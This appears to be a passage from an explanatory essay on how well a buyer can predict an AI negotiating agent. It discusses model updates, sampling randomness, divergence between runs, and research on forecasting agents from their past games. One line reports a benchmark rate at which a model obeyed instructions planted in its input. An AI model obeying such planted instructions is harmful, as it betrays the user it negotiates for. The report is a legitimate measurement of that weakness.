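A company that hosts a model can change its weights or settings without changing its name, so the model a buyer tested in March may have changed by the time the buyer meets the seller's agent in June. The seller's supplier may also still use an older version while the buyer's simulation uses the newest. Dated names reduce this risk. Lu and colleagues, for example, specify that they used the GPT-4o version of 6 August 2024. If a seller's agent discloses only "GPT-4o", the buyer doesn't know which version it runs on.

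No one seems to have published a measurement of how such a silent update changes bargaining. The closest evidence is the differences between named versions, which can be very large. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Across four generations of OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while among Google's models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The 1.5% figure is for GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in its generation, so size may explain part of OpenAI's fall. All 25 models behaved much more alike in games where players only need to coordinate.

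A silent update would usually be smaller than a new generation, so these figures probably overstate the danger. But 400 examples were enough to change GPT-4o's replies, so an update doesn't have to be large to change a model's behavior. The buyer is safest if she reruns her tests shortly before she negotiates, using the same dated version as the seller's agent if she can find out which one it is.

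## Repeated runs of an unchanged agent

Even if the buyer had an exact copy of the seller's agent, with the same model, prompt, code and conversation record, sampling would limit her predictions. If the agent has a 70% chance of accepting $19,000, as in the earlier example, she can't be right more than 70% of the time. If she runs the copy once and expects the real agent to do the same, she is right only 58% of the time, because both accept in 49% of cases and both refuse in 9%.

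How often an agent agrees with itself therefore limits anyone who simulates it. If two runs make the same yes-or-no choice with probability *A*, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ½√(2*A* − 1)

With *A* at 0.58, this gives 0.7.

### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example of one step for a customer-service agent, treating each of four possible actions as a single token. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request.

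The program turns the scores *z* into probabilities with a formula called softmax, in which *T* is the temperature:

Probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ (sum of exp(*z*/*T*) over all tokens)

At a temperature of 1, the four exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 19.13. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. The agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.637 and escalates the case if it is between 0.637 and 0.839. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the candidates for the next token.

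The table shows how temperature changes these probabilities. The last column is the sum of their squares, which is the chance that two independent runs choose the same action.

| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 47% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 32% |

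The random numbers come from a program that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. Two copies of an agent with the same seed, input, settings and arithmetic will therefore write the same text. The buyer cannot learn the seed the seller's agent uses, so she cannot predict its draws.

### Why answers can differ at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the softmax formula would divide by zero, so programs usually pick the token with the highest score instead. The same input should then always produce the same text, but models hosted online by companies often give different answers.

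Repeated runs can differ partly because computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The order in which a computer adds numbers can therefore change the result slightly.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the varying order of a server's sums to batch size. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the best order for its sums depends on the size of the batch. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the last digits of a model's scores. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, that can change which one scores highest. Many engineers had thought that the order varied because a chip's parallel processors finish at unpredictable times.

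The company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten routines took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26, even after some optimisation.

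*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem and mentions a cheaper method that enforces it only for requests that need it. But a supplier of bargaining agents has little reason to pay for exact repetition, and the buyer can't control how busy the supplier's server is.

Repeated runs can produce different text but the same decision. Two runs can word Feynman's birthplace differently and both be correct, and a seller's agent can refuse an offer of $19,000 in many ways. Numerical rounding can change whether the agent accepts the offer if the agent is nearly indifferent, or if an early change in wording leads it to reason differently.

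### Why chance can look like 1% or 25%

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) measured how much repeated runs differ on six sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and writing sonnets. They tested 12 models and, separately, 10 ways of prompting one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to reason. They ran every combination 30 times.

Differences between repeated runs explained 0.6% of the variance in scores in the comparison of models and 1.2% in the comparison of reasoning methods, while 26.7% and 24.8%, respectively, remained unexplained. The small differences between runs suggest that chance hardly matters, but it could matter a great deal if it accounts for much of the unexplained variance.

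The figures differ because the "repeat" effect measures only whether a whole run scored higher or lower than other runs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, independently of the others. Nobody could predict any single answer better than chance, but most runs would score between 40 and 60 because lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out. The repeat effect would account for only about 1% of the variance in the answers, and the other 99% would count as unexplained.

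Most of the unexplained quarter is probably chance of this kind. Potatmitis and colleagues calculated it after accounting for how difficult each question was and how well each model or method did on each question, so what remains is mostly variation between runs of the same system on the same question. Some of it may come from the grading, because another language model marked one set of answers.

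Messing (2026) found a similar pattern when language models judged the safety of answers (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). Differences between repeats of the same judgement made up a large part of the variance for single answers, but less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall average.

In ReasonBENCH, scores varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7. Batching may be one reason for the variation at temperature 0, and some of the reasoning methods make random choices of their own.

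### Chance compared with wording

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared how much chance and prompt wording affect a model's answers. They asked 12 models ten survey questions about values, such as whether most people can be trusted. To measure the effect of chance, they asked each question ten times with different seeds. To measure the effect of wording, they used 30 system prompts that all told the model to answer as an ordinary person but varied in phrasing and tone.

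Seven of the models with publicly downloadable weights have results for all ten questions, which makes 70 comparisons. Answers varied more between seeds in 37 comparisons, more between wordings in 16, and equally between both in 17. Chance therefore seems to affect these models' answers at least as much as wording does.

However, the researchers ran these models at temperature 1 when they varied the seed and at temperature 0 when they varied the wording, which makes chance look more important. They used the same default temperature for both tests of GPT-4o-mini. Its answers varied more between wordings on three questions, more between seeds on one, and equally on six. At that temperature, chance also causes some of the variation between wordings, so this comparison favours wording.

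Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave identical answers in all ten repeats, but only because the researchers used settings that removed the randomness. When they changed the wording, its answer to a question about homosexuality differed from the original in 25 of 29 cases. A buyer who saw only the repeats would have greatly overestimated how predictable this answer was.

### How small differences grow

An agent makes several choices in a negotiation, and each one affects the next. Suppose the buyer records one run of her exact copy and compares the real agent with it. If each of five successive choices has a 95% chance of matching, given that all the earlier ones matched, the whole path matches with probability

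0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

With 20 choices, the probability falls to 36%. The two runs could still end at the same price through different choices, so the chance of the same outcome may be higher.

Repeated runs of the same tool-using agent often diverge early. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models on 100 tasks and ran each task ten times. For a Llama model, the actions in two runs matched 38% of the time at the first step, 27% at the second and 13% at the third. For a Claude model, they still matched 74% of the time at the second step. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that 60% of first differences between runs came within the first two steps, and that agents were less consistent when the task was ambiguous. Vague instructions from a seller may therefore make her agent harder to predict, even for someone who has read them.

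In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), committees of five AI agents discussed policy questions for 20 rounds and recommended one of three options. The researchers ran the same committee about 20 times at temperature 0 and measured how far apart the runs' average preferences were in each round. On one health question, the fitted growth rate implies that the distance between runs of a committee of identical GPT-4.1-mini agents grew by a factor of about 1.5 between rounds 3 and 20. The factor was about 2.5 when the agents had different roles, and about five when the committee mixed different models without roles.

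Shimao and colleagues then ran a smaller Qwen model on their own hardware, with settings that made repeated runs identical. They wrote 20 versions of each scenario with the same facts and options but small changes in wording or layout. The discussions still diverged, and the committee often reached a different recommendation. A buyer who gets a few words of an agent's prompt wrong can therefore mispredict its choice, even if the agent gives its owner the same result on every run.

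Memory seems to contribute to the growth of these differences. They grew more slowly in all four scenarios tested when the agents saw only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15. Differences may grow similarly in negotiations, since a negotiating agent also rereads earlier messages, but a negotiation usually has fewer participants and rounds.

### Repeated runs in games and bargaining

In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had four small open-weight models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, 100 times in each setting. They report that all 100 games in a setting were identical at temperature 0. They ran the models with a program designed for a user's own computer, where other people's requests would not affect the batch size. This may be why their games repeated exactly, whereas hosted models' outputs often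 don't.

The paper describes some of these models as highly unstable, but its instability score is a poor measure of agreement between runs. The score is based on how far the average cooperation rate in each round deviates from a smooth curve. A model that cooperates in every odd round and defects in every even one scores as unstable, even though its next move is predictable. If a model instead cooperates throughout half of its games and defects throughout the other half, it scores as perfectly stable because the average is 50% in every round.

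*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) resembles the car sale more closely, because its agents bargain on behalf of a user. It ran two small models through the same set of negotiations with three different seeds. Gemma-4-E4B met the benchmark's standard for success in 54%, 54% and 56% of cases, and Qwen3.5-9B in 30%, 30% and 29%. Individual negotiations could turn out differently, but the overall rates hardly changed. Rates based on fewer cases varied more. For example, Qwen obeyed instructions planted in its input 57% of the time with one seed, but 46% and 47% with the others.

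These rates don't show how often two identical agents would give the same answer to the same offer. An agent could succeed in 54% of negotiations because it always succeeds in the same 54%, or because it has about a 54% chance in each one. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which repeated tasks with clinical agents, similarly warns that a benchmark score can stay the same while the actions behind it change. In that study, though, agents changed their orders between runs only on tasks they failed at least once.

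### Predicting one run or the odds

The buyer can estimate the odds of a choice even when she can't predict the choice itself. If she runs an exact copy *n* times and it accepts with probability *p*, her estimate of *p* has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 0.7, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points after 100 runs and 1.4 after 1,000. More runs never raise the buyer's accuracy on a single decision above 70%, but she may not need higher accuracy. In the earlier example where a refusal ends the talks, offering $19,000 instead of $19,500 is worthwhile if the chance of acceptance is above 50%, and after 100 runs she can be fairly sure that it is. She has a 30% chance of losing the car, but the lower offer is still the better choice on average.

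She can estimate the odds of different outcomes for a whole negotiation in the same way, by running it many times and recording the final prices. The runs will soon differ from one another, and probably none will match the real negotiation word for word. But she can use them to estimate, for example, that the price will probably be between $19,000 and $19,500, or that one sale in five will fail.

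She can also stop differences from building up by discarding her old simulations after each real message from the seller's agent and starting new ones from the actual conversation. She then has to predict only one reply at a time. This works less well if the agent keeps private notes, because the notes in her copy may differ from the real ones even when the messages are the same.

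## Direct attempts to predict an agent's next move

A buyer dealing with a seller's agent will have the conversation so far, perhaps the model's name, and perhaps a record of how the agent dealt with other people, but almost never an exact copy of the agent. Shapira and colleagues tested how well the conversation and the record predict an agent's next move when its prompts and code are hidden.

The agents came from a university hackathon in December 2025, where 34 teams competed for a $2,000 prize. The agents played two games from the GLEE tournament: "bargaining", over how to split a sum, and "negotiation", over a price. Every agent had to run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but the teams chose their own prompts, control logic and fallback rules. Teams could revise their agents between the competition's four stages, and the researchers count each stage's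 version as a separate agent. The data cover 91 agents, 4,921 games and 11,341 decisions to accept or refuse an offer.

The predictor estimates either the chance that an agent will accept an offer or the amount that the agent will offer next. From the current game, it receives only what a counterparty could see, which is the public rules and the offers and messages so far. It also receives *K* complete earlier games by the same agent, where *K* is 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16. When *K* is 0, the predictor has no information about the agent beyond its earlier moves in the current game. A bargaining game in the data contains about three decisions to accept or refuse, so 16 games contain nearly 50.

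### How the predictor works

The researchers turn each decision into a row in a table. About two dozen columns describe the rules, the round, the current offer and up to five earlier offers with their replies. Five more columns summarise the latest messages as numbers.

The remaining columns come from a small language model, such as Google's Gemma 2 2B, which reads the game and the conversation up to the point where the agent must answer. The researchers discard the small model's answer and keep its hidden state, the numbers inside the network just before it answers. These numbers can contain information about the situation that the answer doesn't reveal.

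The program TabPFN then predicts the missing entry in a new row from the other rows, without retraining. Those rows hold up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 models in the GLEE tournament, plus the decisions in the target's *K* earlier games. One set of columns marks which agent made each decision. None of the 13 models was a Gemini 2.5 model. They all had the same system prompt, so they differ only in their base model, whereas the agents TabPFN has to predict differ mainly in their instructions and code.

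### What a record of past games adds

The table shows the AUC for accept-or-refuse decisions. The first two rows are for the version of the predictor that uses Gemma's hidden state. The third is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was asked to predict the agent's decision from the current game and the agent's past games, without the decisions from the GLEE tournament.

| Past games in the record | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
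|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based predictor, bargaining | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-based predictor, negotiation | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemini asked directly, negotiation | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

In bargaining, the Gemma-based predictor ranked an accepted offer above a refused one in two out of three pairs when it had seen none of the agent's earlier games, and in five out of six when it had seen 16. The first two games accounted for about a third of the improvement. Seeing earlier games helped less in negotiation, partly because the predictor was already more accurate there without them. Some negotiation decisions are easy to predict. For example, if the rules allow only one offer and both sides' values are public, an agent gains by accepting any price that is better for it than its own value.

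The offers and rules help prediction more than the messages do. With 16 past games, removing the columns for offers and rules lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.62 in negotiation and from 0.83 to 0.78 in bargaining, while removing the summary of the messages changed it by about 0.01 at most. Removing the columns that identify the target's own games lowered the AUC to 0.78 in bargaining but only to 0.82 in negotiation, so the individual agent's habits seem to matter more in bargaining.

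These gains probably overstate how much a similar record would help the car buyer, because the past games closely resembled the ones being predicted. In the second and third stages of the hackathon, all bargaining games had the same sum, cost of delay and limit on rounds, so the record showed how the agent had behaved under the same conditions. A buyer who has seen the seller's agent sell three bicycles has less relevant evidence about how it will sell a car.

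Some of the improvement may also not depend on the individual agent. The first 3,000 rows contain no agents that run on Gemini 2.5 or use a student's control code, so a few games by any other hackathon agent might have helped too. Shapira and colleagues do not report a comparison between records of the target and records of other hackathon agents. That comparison would have been very useful here, because someone who knows only the name of the target's base model might still be able to collect games by other agents that use it.

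However, the AUC doesn't reflect everything that can be learned from an agent's record of past games. The researchers calculated it separately for each agent and then averaged the results, so it measures how well the predictor ranks the offers that one agent received. Suppose agent A accepts any share above 40% of the sum and agent B accepts any share above 60%. A predictor that sets the chance of acceptance equal to the share offered has a perfect AUC for both agents. But it predicts a 55% chance that each will accept an offer of 55%, when A is certain to accept and B is certain to refuse. A buyer deciding whether to offer $19,000 needs to know whether she is dealing with A or B, and a record of past games is a good way to find out.

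Predicting the agents' own offers depends on getting the level right. In negotiation, a predictor without the small language model reached a median R-squared of 0.55 for unfamiliar agents and 0.86 when given 16 of an agent's past games. In bargaining, it reached 0.37 and 0.62. Adding Gemma's hidden state raised the 0.62 to 0.68 and reduced the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473. Only 20 agents had made enough varied offers for the negotiation test, so its results are much less certain than those for bargaining.

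### Gemini as a forecaster

Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the Gemma-based predictor with every length of record, in both games, even though the agents ran on that same Gemini model or its lighter version. In negotiation, it was no better than guessing for agents it had no record of. It improved a good deal with examples, reaching 0.77 in bargaining and 0.79 in negotiation with 16 past games. It lacked the GLEE decisions that the Gemma-based predictor could draw on, which may explain part of the gap.

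Its predictions of amounts were far worse. In negotiation, its median R-squared was −8.0 for agents it had never seen, meaning its squared errors were nine times as large as those from always guessing the agent's average offer. That is a hard standard, because a forecaster who has never seen the agent doesn't know its average. With 16 games, R-squared improved to 0.51. In bargaining, it started at −2.8 and was still −0.3 after 16 games.

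Gemini had to answer without reasoning first, which held it back in some cases. In a pilot with five agents per game, the researchers let it write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning. For strangers in negotiation, its AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.70, ahead of the table-based predictor's 0.62 on the same agents. In bargaining with 16 games, it rose from 0.73 to 0.81, still behind the table-based predictor's 0.88. In negotiation with 16 games, it fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Five agents are too few to show whether reasoning helps in general, but the results cast doubt on the idea that direct forecasting by a language model is always inferior, particularly as stronger models than Gemini 2.5 Flash now exist.

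Training may also make finished models worse at predicting others. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, one version from before and one from after the training that fits a model to human preferences, on more than 10,000 decisions that people made in multi-round games. The versions without this training predicted people's choices better by nearly ten to one. Gemini could have the same weakness, but this result is about predicting people and may not apply to predicting the hackathon agents, which ran on models that had also been through such training.

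### The simulation that nobody has reported

The hackathon study shows that asking a model for a forecast is a poor way to use knowledge of the base model. That knowledge could still be useful for simulating the agent, which the study did not test. Gemini had to predict how another negotiator would behave. In a simulation, it would get the agent's side of the game and a guess at the agent's prompt, then make the decision itself. This might work better because a model can reproduce its own habits when it acts even if it describes them badly.

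The closest test in the study used the small language models. Each prompt ended just before the agent's decision, so the researchers could measure how likely each small model was to write "accept" rather than "reject". They compared these probabilities with what the hackathon agents did.

| Small model | Developer | AUC, bargaining | AUC, negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | 0.55 | 0.40 |
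| Qwen3 1.7B | Alibaba | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | 0.58 | 0.45 |

An AUC of 0.40 means that Gemma tended to give higher probabilities to the offers the agents refused. When the researchers passed Gemma's probability through TabPFN, which could correct its scale and direction using the example games, the AUC was still only 0.585 in bargaining and 0.464 in negotiation. The wrong model can therefore mislead a buyer about which offers an agent will accept. But these models are tiny, they did not have the agents' prompts or private values, and none of them is Gemini 2.5, so their failure is weak evidence about how a simulation with the right model would perform.

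The models' hidden states were still useful. With 16 past games in bargaining, the full predictor scored 0.83 with Gemma, 0.83 with Qwen and 0.81 with Llama. A model from the same company as the agents' base model had almost no advantage.

A proper test would give several substitutes the same decision the agent faced, run each one perhaps 20 times, and use the share of acceptances as the forecast.

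| Substitute for the agent | What its score would show |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 with the game's standard prompt | How far the model's name alone goes |
| Gemini 2.5 with several guessed bargaining prompts | Whether sensible guesses improve on that |
| Another company's model with the same guessed prompts | Whether the name mattered |
| Gemini 2.5 with the agent's real prompt | How much the prompt adds |
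| The agent's complete program, run again | The limit that chance sets |

The complete program matters for judging the other scores because randomness in an agent's choices limits how well anyone can predict them. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of accepting each of half the offers it receives, and a 20% chance of accepting each of the rest. Even someone who knows these odds exactly gets an AUC of 0.80. If the hackathon agents were that random, the Gemma-based predictor would already be close to the best possible score, but if they nearly always repeated their choices, a much higher score would be possible.

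The test should also add each simulation's forecast to the predictor's table as an extra column. That would show how much knowing the model's name helps when the predictor has no record of the agent, and how much it still helps when the predictor has 2 or 16 of the agent's games.

This experiment looks feasible. Shapira and colleagues describe a dataset with the complete code of 23 agents from the final round. Running 100 decisions per agent 20 times with each of five substitutes would take 230,000 model calls. At the price per call in their pilot, that would cost about $1,800, and somewhat more if an agent calls its model several times per decision. The IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition* (2026), an open contest in August with $6,000 in prizes, may also provide new agents if the entrants are willing to disclose their models and code.

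### Models trained to predict themselves

Research on whether models can predict their own behavior gives some indirect evidence. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict how they would answer hypothetical questions, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be odd or even, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers then asked each model the original question separately and compared its answer with its prediction. The models could not reason in writing before predicting.

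Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always named the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama's behaviour, then tested how well each predicted Llama's answers. GPT-4o was generally the more capable model, but Llama's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points. The researchers conclude that a model has "privileged access" to information about itself that another model can't learn from examples.

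Similarity could explain the result without any special self-knowledge. A model might predict its answer by working the answer out internally and reporting one feature of it. Any other model that tends to give the same answers could then make the same prediction. Binder and colleagues deliberately compared models that behave differently, so they show that Llama predicts its own answers better than GPT-4o does. To show that Llama has an advantage over every other model, they would also have to show that it outperforms a very similar one, such as a slightly different version of Llama.

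Their second experiment doesn't show whether a model has special access to itself. They changed a model's behaviour with further training, and its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. This would happen if the model had such access, but also if it simply worked out the answer with its changed weights.

The buyer can use the result under either explanation. If similarity explains it, a simulation with the seller's base model should predict the seller's choices better than one with an unrelated model, and a closely related model might do nearly as well. Fine-tuning the seller's agent would weaken the advantage by making the agent less similar to the released model.

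This result covers much simpler behavior than bargaining. The models predicted simple features of short answers but failed when the answer was long, such as a story. Training in self-prediction also did not make them better at coordinating with copies of themselves. Someone who can run the seller's base model can test what it does instead of asking it to predict its own behavior.

In a later study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted concepts directly in the internal activity of Anthropic's models and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. The experiment tested awareness of an internal state rather than prediction of a choice, but the low detection rate gives little reason to rely on a model's description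 of itself.

Similarity also seems to matter more than identity when models decide whether to cooperate. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves.

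### Simulating an opponent from its past games

Someone who doesn't know the base model can still build a simulation from the agent's past behaviour. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that negotiate repeatedly with the same opponent. One game was a sale between a buyer with a private budget and a seller with a private cost, and the other was an exchange of resources.

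Before each move, the agent gives a language model the record of all earlier negotiations. The model summarises the opponent's strategy and then imitates the opponent. The agent drafts several moves, each following a different strategy. For each one, it simulates the rest of the negotiation against the imitated opponent, and it then makes the move with the best simulated result. The agent's weights never change.

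The method is based on fictitious play, an old idea in game theory. In a simple game, a player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and picks the best reply to those frequencies. If a seller accepted a certain offer in six of eight earlier games, the player estimates a 75% chance that the seller will accept it again. With some added randomness, the player's average result approaches that of the best fixed strategy. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* games, so halving it takes four times as many games. This guarantee applies to games with a short list of actions. Negotiators almost never write the same message twice, so the researchers use a language model to imitate the opponent instead of counting.

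They also tested whether agents adapt without this help. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times in a row, with the earlier negotiations included in their input. The test used seven different prompts. In most pairings, the agent earned about as much in its last five negotiations as in its first five. Agents evidently don't always make good use of the records they have, as Gemini's weak forecasts in the hackathon study also suggest.

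Simulating the opponent significantly improved earnings over repeated negotiations, but higher earnings don't prove that the simulation predicts the opponent accurately. Liu and colleagues even instruct the simulation to be optimistic, so when the opponent's response is uncertain, it assumes one that suits their agent. This encourages the agent to try bold offers and learn from the replies. That makes sense for a dealer who will meet the same agent many times, but a person buying one car would take on the risk of bold offers with no later negotiation in which to use what the agent learned.

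### Being told the opponent's type or having to infer it

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured earnings and forecasts separately. The models played 50-round games of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a round if both players choose the same place, and otherwise the hider wins. The opponents were programs, some of which followed simple patterns while others were designed to predict the model's next move. The researchers knew the programs' exact odds in each round, so they could score a forecast against the true probability, not just against one random draw.

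Skill at playing often did not match skill at forecasting. After training on examples of good moves, Qwen2.5-7B scored better in several match-ups, but its forecasts of the opponent's next choice remained worse than always answering 50%.

A description of the opponent helped much more. The researchers trained another version of Qwen2.5-7B directly on the opponents' probabilities and told it the type and settings of the program it faced. Its forecasts were typically off by about 11 percentage points. When they removed the description and left only the record of earlier rounds, the typical error on the same decisions rose to about 23 points. They then trained the model further, leaving the description out of half the examples. This reduced the error on new matches without the description from about 22 to 18 points, although forecasts for one type of opponent got worse.

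The much stronger GPT-5.4 had a similar difficulty. In a small test with 54 decisions, it picked the best action 67% of the time. This rose to 96% when the researchers told it what its opponent currently expected it to do. Asking GPT-5.4 to work out and write down the opponent's expectation itself did not reliably improve its forecasts. A trained predictor given the same record did better, although it had practiced on this game.

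The description that helped in the Qwen experiment contained the opponent's type and settings, but not the exact rules by which it updated its expectations. For the seller's agent, the equivalent would be the general strategy in its prompt or code and the seller's minimum price. The base model's name is much less specific, so these results support finding out how the seller has set up its agent at least as much as finding out which model it uses.

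Agents can get better at inferring such hidden facts. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a training method in which a model first guesses the other side's private information and then chooses its move. The model earns a reward when its guess correctly predicts what the other side does next, and it is never told the true answer during training. Agents trained this way outperformed agents trained only to choose good moves in bargaining and in a simplified form of poker.

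### Combining the name with observed moves

*EpiAgent* bases its reward on Bayes' rule, which also shows how a buyer could use a model's name and an agent's moves together:

P(guess | moves) ∝ P(guess) × P(first move | guess) × P(second move | guess) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each probability after the first is the chance of a move, given the guess and everything that happened before that move. A guess becomes more likely if it makes the observed moves likely.

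Suppose the car buyer thinks the seller's minimum price is equally likely to be $18,800 or $19,300. She simulates the negotiation many times with each minimum, using the seller's base model. The simulated agent always refuses $18,500, whichever minimum it has, so she learns nothing about the minimum from the real agent's refusal of that offer. But the simulated agent comes down to $19,700 by the third round in 60% of runs with the lower minimum and only 20% with the higher one. The real agent also came down that far, so the probability of the lower minimum rises from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

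If the simulated agent accepts $19,000 in 80% of runs with the lower minimum and never with the higher one, her forecast rises from 40% to 60%. In the earlier example where a refusal ends the talks, she should offer $19,000 only if the chance of acceptance is above 50%, so the concession changes her decision. Knowing the model's name matters because another model might come down to $19,700 equally often with both minimums, and she would then learn nothing from the same concession. Nobody seems to have tested whether this combination improves forecasts for agents with hidden prompts.

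Existing studies use different targets to measure how useful a base model's name is for prediction and how useful an agent's record is. The best figure for the name comes from Cuhel and colleagues, who observed a model in 5 to 10 test scenarios and used the results to forecast its behaviour in others, with an average R-squared of 0.51 and a maximum of 0.70. Anyone who knows an agent's base model and has access to it can run such tests before a negotiation. However, the study tested models in the researchers' own scenarios, not agents with a stranger's instructions. It also found that an instruction to be rational moved some models in opposite directions, so a profile made with one prompt could give the wrong prediction for an agent with another.

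In the hackathon study, predictors with no examples from the agents' base model reached an AUC of 0.67 in bargaining and 0.74 in negotiation for agents they had never seen before. Much of what an agent does next apparently follows from the offer and the rules, or from habits that many models share. Knowing the base model could improve a forecast only by adding information beyond these. The buyer also couldn't have used it to tell the tough agents from the soft ones among the 91, since they all ran on two closely related models.

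A record of an agent's past moves has a clear advantage over the name of its base model, because the prompt, the code, any fine-tuning and the model all influenced those moves. After 16 similar games, the name probably adds little to the record. It may still add a good deal after only one or two games, or in a situation that the record doesn't cover.

A buyer would have trouble getting any record, because a private seller sells one car and her agent's past deals, if there are any, are not public. A dealer who meets agents from the same supplier every day could collect hundreds of negotiations and learn how the supplier's prompt and code affect the agents' behavior, but not each seller's minimum price. Such a record also goes out of date when the supplier revises its agents. The hackathon teams revised theirs between stages without changing the model family.
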